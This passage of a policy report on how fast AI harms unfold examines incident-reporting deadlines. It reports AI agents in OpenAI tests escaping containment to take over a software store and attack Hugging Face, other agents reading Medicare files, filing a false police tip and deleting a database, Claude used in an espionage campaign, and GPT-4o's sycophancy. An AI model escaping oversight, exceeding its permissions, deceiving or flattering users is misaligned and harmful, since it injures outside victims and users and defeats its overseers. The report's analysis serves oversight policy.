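| Takeover of OpenAI's software store, 26 June–5 July 2026 | About nine days | A day to the first alert, nine to finding the takeover | OpenAI | OpenAI took the store offline |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | About 58 hours | Less than 58 hours for Hugging Face, nine days for OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut the agents' access, after many runs had ended |
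| Break-in to OpenAI's cloud systems, 19 July 2026 | Several hours | The same day | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |
| Medicare files, June 2026 | About an hour | Up to 54 days | OpenAI | Nobody at the time; Services Australia later took the portal offline |
| False tip in Philadelphia, July 2026 | One form submission | 72 days | Anthropic | The police system flagged the tip as spam |
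| Deleted database at Replit, July 2025 | Seconds, according to the agent | Soon afterwards | The user | Nobody, since the deletion was already complete |

OpenAI's security tools raised an alert within about a day when its own systems were the target, but when the agents harmed somebody else, the developer took between nine and 72 days to find out. This is roughly as expected, since a developer's security tools monitor its own network and the clearest signs of an outside attack are in the victim's logs. In the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases, the victim's defences stopped the harm before the developer knew about it.

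OpenAI did not always contain the agents after detecting their activity. On 27 June, its responders traced the activity to the right test within a day but let it continue. After the second alert, they closed the route the agents had used, but agents reached the internet by another route about a day after the tests resumed.

Better monitoring might shorten the lag considerably. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them. The agents in the attack ran without it. OpenAI later applied the system to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself on an attack it already understood, but they suggest that the nine-day lag was due partly to how OpenAI had set up its tests and not only to the speed of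 the agents.

Six incidents are too few to estimate a typical lag, and they aren't independent, because three belong to the same series of events at OpenAI. Most came to light because OpenAI or Anthropic searched its records and chose to publish what it found. The table therefore omits incidents that nobody has noticed and those at companies that search less carefully. It also can't show how often deployed agents cause harm, because five of the six incidents happened during internal testing or research, and in the ExploitGym runs OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have.

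Usable warnings preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but they concerned events that were not reportable. California officials decided that even the attack fell below the state's threshold. If the law had covered a serious loss of control inside a company, and the deadline had started with the responders' findings on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. A 15-day report would have been due on 12 July, while the break-in was under way. If the deadline had instead started with the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over the software store, the 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in, and the 15-day report on 20 July, a week after it ended.

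In this case, the authorities would have heard before the harm under a 72-hour deadline, but after it under a 15-day deadline. But on 27 June OpenAI's responders thought the run could safely continue, so a report that repeated their assessment would have given the authorities little reason to step in. A report sent after 5 July could have described a confirmed takeover.

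## How fast AI-enabled cyberattacks spread

In most AI-enabled cyberattacks, a person chooses the targets and AI tools do part of the hacking, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their target themselves. The harm from an attack can spread deeper into one victim's network or outward to other victims, and warning others mainly helps against the outward spread.

### Three measures of speed

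The figures in this table come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response business.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Figure for 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | An attacker first gets into a network | The attacker moves to another system inside it | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
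| Time to exploit | A software flaw or its patch becomes public | Attackers first use the flaw | Minus seven days on average | Mandiant |
| Dwell time | An intruder gets in | Somebody notices | 14 days (median) | Mandiant |

CrowdStrike's breakout figure covers criminals, not state spies. The company describes it as a 65% increase in speed, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that attackers in one intrusion began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in these numbers because faster attacks give customers a reason to buy its products, and no official body appears to publish a comparable average.

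The nearest official figure comes from a November 2026 FBI notice about ARTEX, a publicly available program that uses language models to automate hacking. Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to the notice as quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*. The three hours aren't a breakout time, because they include time before the attacker got in.

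Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group's first access and its handover of that access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). This handover time is easily mistaken for a breakout time. The drop mostly shows that criminal groups now arrange or automate their handovers in advance.

The time to exploit is negative because attackers often use a flaw before its maker has patched or disclosed it, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings by the security company Positive Technologies. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero, even if attackers start using most flaws only after they are published. CrowdStrike also reports a 42% increase in flaws exploited before disclosure. Even an immediate public warning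 about these flaws comes too late for the first victims.

Median dwell time, the time an intruder goes unnoticed, rose from 11 days to 14, almost as long as California's reporting window. Mandiant attributes the rise to spies and malicious insiders who prioritize long-term, hidden access. Dwell time can reach four months in espionage cases, according to Positive Technologies. The same attack can have a fast breakout and a long dwell time. For example, an intruder may reach a second machine in half an hour and then read the victim's email for two weeks.

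All of these figures except the FBI's cover attacks with and without AI, so they can't show how much time AI saves. Their data also end in December 2025, before the release of the models that did best in the government tests described below.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of AI in a real campaign. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes the Chinese state sponsored, used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

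Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from looking for flaws to using them. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw and get in, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes.

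If those figures are typical, one operator could in principle supervise two dozen intrusions at once. The number of victims a small group can attack in the same week has changed more than the speed of each attack. Taking hours per victim is not especially fast compared with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, though the two figures measure different things.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detection. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to detect.

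The bans may not have ended the harm either. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could stay inside the networks without using Claude again, and only the victims could remove them.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could compare with their own logs. It inferred the 80–90% share from the pace and volume of requests but did not release the data. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

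*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025, Ars Technica) quotes security specialists who doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Its report recommends using AI for cyber defence, which the company also sells.

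The campaign probably happened broadly as Anthropic describes it, since an account of its own product breaking into government agencies reflects badly on the company. The 80–90% figure is less certain. Even if it is right, the model's share of the work doesn't show how fast the attack was, because the model may have spent many of its requests on checks that a skilled hacker would have skipped.

### The 32-step simulated attack

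Government tests provide better-controlled evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's multi-step cyber test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By July, two later models completed nearly all the steps on average, according to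 The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A setup error gave both models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

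The 20 hours for "The Last Ones" measure human effort, not the model's run time. Actual run times are available for "Zero Energy". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 and 42.6 hours for the two models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably its fastest run. A 72-hour reporting window is longer than both medians, even without adding time for detection.

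A simulation like this shows whether a model can carry an attack through a network without help. It doesn't show how quickly attacks would spread between real organizations, for several reasons:

- The models started with access to the network. A real attacker has to obtain that access separately for each victim.
- Nobody was defending. "The Last Ones" also carried no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could be as noisy as it liked.
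- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the "Zero Energy" test, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- Each run covered one isolated network, with no second company to attack next.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity authority, also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organization or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings a lower bound on what the models can do.

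An attacker doesn't need a high success rate to compromise many networks quickly. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts would compromise about 60 of 100 similar, undefended networks if the attacker already had access to them all. If the attacker could also pay for enough computing to run the attacks in parallel, all 100 would take roughly as long as one.

The tests also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. The trend measures models' ability rather than the speed of any one attack, but it means that tasks beyond every model in April may be possible for one by December.

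### The Slammer worm as an upper bound

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how fast code can spread without making any decisions. Each infected server sent copies of one small packet to random internet addresses, infecting any unpatched Microsoft database server that received one. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

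Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that would take under two and a half minutes. The Slammer worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the network.

An AI-directed attack is very unlikely to spread nearly that fast, because a model has to examine each network and work out what to do there. The FBI's upper figure for the faster ARTEX intrusions is three hours. If every compromised organization led to one more every three hours, the same 16 doublings would take about two days, which is still less than 72 hours.

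There is no sign that the campaigns described here grew this way. The GTG-1002 operators worked through chosen targets, so the number of victims depended on how many attacks they ran at once, not on how many organizations they had already compromised. However, compromising a shared supplier can have a somewhat similar effect without a worm. In one ARTEX case, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted logins to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, according to the FBI notice quoted by Human Events.

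People do not always act on warnings. Microsoft had published a patch six months before the Slammer worm appeared, but tens of thousands of servers still lacked it.

### Warnings between victims

When an agent deletes one company's database, warning other companies does little to limit that incident. But a flaw in widely used software threatens everyone who runs it, and attackers usually reach them at different times. The first victim's report may therefore protect later victims even if it comes too late to help the first, provided it identifies the flaw or the attack method and reaches people who can act on it. Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

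Attackers had been using the ARTEX program since at least August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*. The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October, one day after a 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have expired.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, warned about a tool called ARTEX on 5 November, and the FBI followed on 13 November. The Commission acknowledged the attack on its systems only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission would not name the tool used, but Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified it as ARTEX. CERT-EU was therefore able to warn others two weeks before the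 Commission publicly acknowledged the attack, while the investigation was still open.

More governments reported attacks after these warnings. Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November of a breach in its export-control system and restored the service on 28 November, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Czechia took its citizen portal and electronic ID service offline that weekend after a cyberattack.

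It is unclear whether the warnings failed. Officials have not said that the Canadian or Czech attackers used ARTEX, and the Canadian government had detected suspicious activity over several weeks, some of which may have preceded the warnings. No one can count the organizations that read a warning and closed the security gap in time. The original copy of ARTEX went offline in October, but other copies remained available, so organizations were still at risk.

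### What the AI developer can see

A developer that runs its model on its own servers may notice misuse before any victim does. Each of the roughly 30 organizations in the GTG-1002 campaign could see only the activity on its own network, while Anthropic could see requests aimed at all of them. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report contains 37 labels like GTG-1002, though some may not concern hacking. In Mandiant's 2025 data, 34% of victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a digest of Mandiant's report.

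GTG-1002 would probably have fallen outside the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's law, even if the law had been in force. A developer can therefore be the first to know that 30 organizations are under attack and have no duty under that law to tell anyone.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and the developer can't see what attackers do with the model on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap held, open models would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the jump Mythos Preview made.

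Cost would not stop many attackers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $46 with the best open model it tested and about $85 with the older closed models of similar ability.

When an attacker uses an open model, the developer's reporting deadline could start only after a victim or investigator identified the model and told the developer, which may never happen. ARTEX users can connect it to different language models, and a victim's logs record what the attacker did on the network but not which model chose the commands. Hugging Face had detailed logs in July and still could not tell whose model had attacked it.

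## How fast a faulty model update reaches its users

A company that runs a chatbot can change it for all its users at once, whereas an attacker has to break into networks one after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are hosted models, meaning they run on the provider's servers and users send requests to them over the internet. Once the provider puts a new version on those servers, the new version answers the next request. Users install nothing and may not know about the change.

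A provider can update an AI system by retraining the model, rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message) or changing the surrounding software. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps for ChatGPT. Staff test possible improvements separately, combine them in one model and run automated tests on it. Experts also talk to it. Then a small group of users gets it in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the update to everyone.

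A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that these tests miss. The provider gives the update to a small share of users, watches for trouble and then increases the share. A rollback returns users to the previous version, but it takes time. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

### The arithmetic of exposure

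The harm from a faulty update depends on how many people have it, how often it produces a harmful answer and how long it stays live:

harmful exchanges = weekly users × harmful exchanges per user per week × weeks until rollback

In September 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose a faulty update reaches all of them and produces one harmful exchange per 100,000 users a week. This rate is invented, and real rates could be far higher or lower.

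| Time from release to rollback | Harmful exchanges |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 1,700 |
| 72 hours | About 5,100 |
| One week | 12,000 |
| 15 days | About 25,700 |

Using OpenAI's earlier figure of 900 million weekly users would make each number a quarter lower. The periods match common reporting windows, but users are exposed from release until rollback, regardless of when the developer files its report.

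If only 1% of users had the update for its first two days, it would produce about 34 harmful exchanges in that time instead of 3,400. But somebody would have to notice those 34 among the conversations of 12 million people. A smaller test, with 10,000 users over a week, would probably miss the fault, because the expected number of harmful exchanges is 0.1 and the chance of seeing none is about 90%. Rare faults like this one may appear only after the update has reached millions of people, though small tests can catch common ones.

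### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports.

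OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect and began a full rollback on Monday. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a message from Tuesday in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. OpenAI published a first explanation that week and a fuller one on 2 May. The fault therefore lasted about five days, with a partial fix after about three.

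A more cautious rollout might not have helped, because user ratings give few warning signs of a fault that users enjoy. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version, probably in part because it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

### Grok's abusive posts

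Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly from an account on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software behind that account restored old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, sometimes without being prompted to do so.

According to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, which implies that the replies stopped at about 3 p.m. Musk commented on the cause on 9 July, and xAI apologized and published its explanation late on 11 July.

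The problem was easy to detect because anyone on X could see the posts. Their visibility also makes the exposure calculation less useful, since thousands of people can read one public reply, whereas a bad answer in ChatGPT normally reaches one person.

### Grok's sexualized images

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit other people's photos with Grok. Requests to undress women and girls in photos rose sharply between 28 and 31 December, according to the timeline in *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Grok posted the resulting images publicly.

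| Who made the estimate | Period | Sexualized images | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December–8 January | At least 1.8 million | Images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December–8 January | Just over 3 million | Images of men, women or children, including in swimwear or underwear |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours on 5–6 January | About 6,700 an hour | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images |

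*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes the first two figures. Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the 4.4 million to find sexualized images of women and checked a selection by hand. CCDH, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

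The newspaper's total averages about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's about 11,400. The estimates are close, given that they cover different dates and use different definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, which falls between the newspaper's 41% and CCDH's 65%. Musk's company sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, but CCDH is unlikely to have greatly exaggerated, because its findings agree with the others.

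The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample, which extrapolates to 23,338, according to The Decoder. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, slightly overstates the finding by writing "at least" 23,000.

X knew about the images days before it restricted them. Musk responded to the trend on 2 January with a laughing emoji. The company's first official statement, on 3 January, blamed users and announced no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January (9 January in Harrison Dupré's timeline), which greatly reduced the number of images. If the images had appeared at an even rate, about a million of the newspaper's 1.8 million would have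 appeared in the five days between the statement and the limit.

On 14 January, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Grok's separate app and website could still produce sexual images on 22 January, when Conger and colleagues published their article. The flood of public images had mostly ended by then, but there is no clear date when the harm as a whole was contained.

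Governments learned of this without a report from xAI. On 2 January, India's IT ministry ordered X to explain within 72 hours what it had done about the images. When the deadline passed on 5 January, Grok was still producing thousands an hour. That same day, the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January. X answered on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

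### Faulty updates in 2026

Faults in a coding tool can take longer to find. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes that worsened Claude Code's results for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company had fixed all three by 20 April. One change, in early March, lowered the default amount of reasoning, which Fortune (2026) reported while users were still complaining. Another, shipped on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quoted in Willison 2026).

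That bug had been live for up to 25 days when Anthropic finished its fixes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users on a different schedule, so people reported symptoms that didn't match. A gradual rollout limits how many people each change reaches, but it can cause the same confusion if several changes go out at once. In August 2025, an earlier change to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison noted at the time.

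OpenAI also released an update in 2026 that it knew was worse in some respects. On 29 October it gave ChatGPT's free users a new version of GPT-6 Luna, with shorter and less flattering answers. In the company's tests, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. The score on the harder set of health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, according to Infobae, and the score on mental health situations fell by about three points, with a standard error of about one. OpenAI disclosed these results on the day of release. It is hard to call the update faulty, because OpenAI may reasonably have judged the change in style worth the lower scores. Still, a slightly higher error rate across hundreds of millions of users could do more harm than an obvious fault that lasts a day, and it would never produce an incident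 to report.

### CrowdStrike and the difference between containment and recovery

A rollback stops a hosted model from giving new harmful answers, but it can't undo the effects of the old ones. The clearest measurements of how far a faulty update can spread before it is withdrawn come from an ordinary software failure. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time the file hit more than 8.5 million machines, according to The Stack, or about 109,000 a minute.

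CrowdStrike had contained the fault by 05:27, and computers that connected after that were safe. But withdrawing the file did not restart the machines that had already crashed, and recovery took at least a hundred times as long as containment. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many came back within hours. More than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include installations that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that were working again.

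CrowdStrike already used gradual rollouts for new versions of its software, but not for the configuration files it released frequently. It relied on an automated checker to screen those files, and the checker had a bug. The company has since promised to send the files to a small group of machines first.

### Harm that appears weeks later

Harm from a chatbot update is harder to count than crashed computers. Someone who stopped taking medication because GPT-4o's replies supported the idea might have relapsed in June, more than a month after the rollback. Neither the patient nor the doctor would have had much reason to link the relapse to a particular version of ChatGPT. OpenAI listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns in its account, but gave no figures for how many users were harmed.

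Public health statistics probably would not reveal such a fault either. In the invented example, a week of exposure harms at most one person in 100,000, too few to stand out from normal monthly changes in illness. The provider could look for more direct evidence by comparing conversations from the faulty period with earlier ones. However, it would first have to suspect a problem, and the conversations would show what the model advised, not whether users followed the advice.

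A programmer who accepted bad code from Claude Code in late March 2026 may also discover the error late, when the program fails or an attacker finds the weakness. By then the code may have spread into other products. Restoring the coding tool doesn't repair those products, so somebody has to find and rewrite the affected code.

By the time someone discovers harm from a faulty update and the reporting window opens, the developer may have no accurate list of the people it needs to warn.

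### Which cases would be reportable

None of these cases clearly meets the American state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The GPT-4o update and Grok's abusive posts came before California's law took effect, but on the known facts it would not have covered them anyway. The sexualized images continued after the law took effect on 1 January 2026. They did great harm, but users requested them, and the harm was not of a kind the law lists. CrowdStrike's file did not involve a frontier model.

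Even a much deadlier update could fall outside the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". If 60 people died after a chatbot told them to stop taking their medicine, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50, but the definition also requires certain conduct, such as helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously, and bad medical advice normally involves none of it. A state could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, which requires only one death or injury, but the developer would reply that it could still withdraw the update at any time.

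European law comes closer to covering these incidents. The Code of Practice covers serious harm to health and fundamental rights, so a signatory would struggle to argue that millions of sexualized images of real people, some of them children, did not count. The GPT-4o update might count if OpenAI found serious harm to users' health, but it came before the duty took effect in August 2025. The faults in Claude Code look too minor to count unless the resulting code caused serious damage.

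OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) classifies the Grok images as an AI incident, but the OECD's database creates no legal duty. The laws that governments used against X concern illegal content. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, and Ofcom is investigating whether X did so. A fault can reach every user within a day, and this duty applies earlier than any incident report could.

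## Whether a shorter deadline would reduce harm

Most of the harms described so far ended within hours or days, and a report sent on the last lawful day would usually have arrived afterwards. It is natural to conclude that the deadlines should be shorter. The argument has four premises:

1. Many AI harms run their course within hours or days.
2. Reports arrive later than that.
3. A report reduces harm only if it arrives before the harm is over.
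4. The recipient can do something about the harm that the developer cannot.

Even if all four are true, a shorter deadline would not necessarily reduce harm, because it might still be longer than the incident. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three could help with an incident that lasts a week, but not with one that lasts an hour.

California's legislature accepted much of this reasoning but still gave developers 15 days to report incidents. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it called timely reports essential to keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and able to respond.

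### How long the harm lasts

The fastest harms weaken the case for a shorter deadline. According to the Replit agent's output, it deleted a database in seconds, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. No deadline that a company could realistically meet would have gotten a notice to an official in time.

But the weakness behind an incident can remain after the incident ends. An OpenAI agent read the Medicare files in about an hour, yet the portal stayed online for almost three more months. Other harms last longer. For example, Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images for more than a week. A deadline of a few days is most likely to help with harms that continue for days or weeks.

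### Why reports arrive late

A report can be late because the developer noticed the incident late or because it waited after noticing. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* does not distinguish between these delays when it reports that Anthropic hid the false Philadelphia tip from the police for over two months. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine-day delay.

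A deadline that ran from the incident would cover both delays. One analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the window as 15 days from the incident, although the enacted text counts from discovery. Under a rule that counted from the incident, OpenAI's report on the Medicare files would have been due in early July, about five weeks before its security team documented the breach. A company can't meet a deadline for an incident it doesn't know about, but the threat of a fine would give it a strong reason to look for incidents.

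Some delays do come after discovery. OpenAI waited at least 29 days between documenting the Medicare breach and emailing the agency, and a requirement to notify the agency within 72 hours would have removed most of that wait. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the victim on the day it made the connection, so a deadline would not have sped up the notice.

### Whether a late report can still help

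The third premise is too strong if "harm" includes harm from later incidents, because a report that arrives after one attack can still protect a later victim.

Someone who favours shorter deadlines can accept this, because the next incident may come soon. OpenAI's first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a report on it could have helped Hugging Face only if it had arrived within those two weeks. Speed therefore still matters, but nobody knows in advance how quickly a report must arrive to precede the next incident.

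### What the recipient can do

A developer that runs its own model can stop it without asking anyone, and a state official usually can't stop it sooner. California has no power to shut a model down immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But its officials could warn other companies, alert the emergency services or press a developer that has underestimated the danger.

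A government with the power to restrict access to AI models can use it quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

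This case supports the premise that governments can act, but it also shows two difficulties. First, Amazon had warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, so the government did not need an incident report from Anthropic. Second, the decision may have been an overreaction. Warner's office notes that officials cited an undisclosed security concern that was later described as a narrow finding. An official who has to decide within hours of a brief notice could easily overreact too.

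A shutdown power is most useful when the developer refuses to act or misjudges the danger. OpenAI's responders misjudged it when they let the ExploitGym run continue, but an official would have needed enough expertise and access to OpenAI's records to disagree with them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives, which plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. Its members would assess the causes and inform Congress's response. Their work could improve later laws, but a caucus can't order a developer to stop an agent.

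### A simple model of the delay

A small formula shows how the detection lag and the reporting window combine:

share of harm still to come = 2^(−(D + W)/h)

D is the detection lag in days, W is the time from the trigger to the report, and h is the time it takes for half of the remaining harm to occur. The formula assumes that the trigger comes at the end of the detection lag and that the harm fades at a steady rate.

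With h at two days, a lag of nine days and a 72-hour window, the report arrives on day 12. The remaining harm has then halved six times, which leaves 1/64, or 1.6%. The other values follow in the same way:

| Detection lag | 24-hour window | 48-hour window | 72-hour window | 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| One day | 50% | 35% | 25% | 0.4% |

These percentages are upper limits on the harm a report could prevent. If officials could stop a fifth of the remaining harm, a report that arrived with 25% still to come would reduce the total by 5%. The time the recipient takes to act must also be added to D and W. Services Australia took the portal offline about five and a half days after OpenAI's email. With that delay, the 25% in the table would fall to under 4%.

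Detecting an incident a day sooner raises the share as much as reporting it a day sooner, since the formula uses only the sum of the two delays. The longer delay therefore leaves more room for improvement. With a nine-day detection lag and a 72-hour reporting window, reporting immediately on detection would raise the share from 1.6% to only 4.4%, whereas cutting the lag to one day would raise it to 25%. With a one-day lag and a 15-day window, removing the lag would barely raise the share, whereas shortening the window to 72 hours would raise it from 0.4% to 25%.

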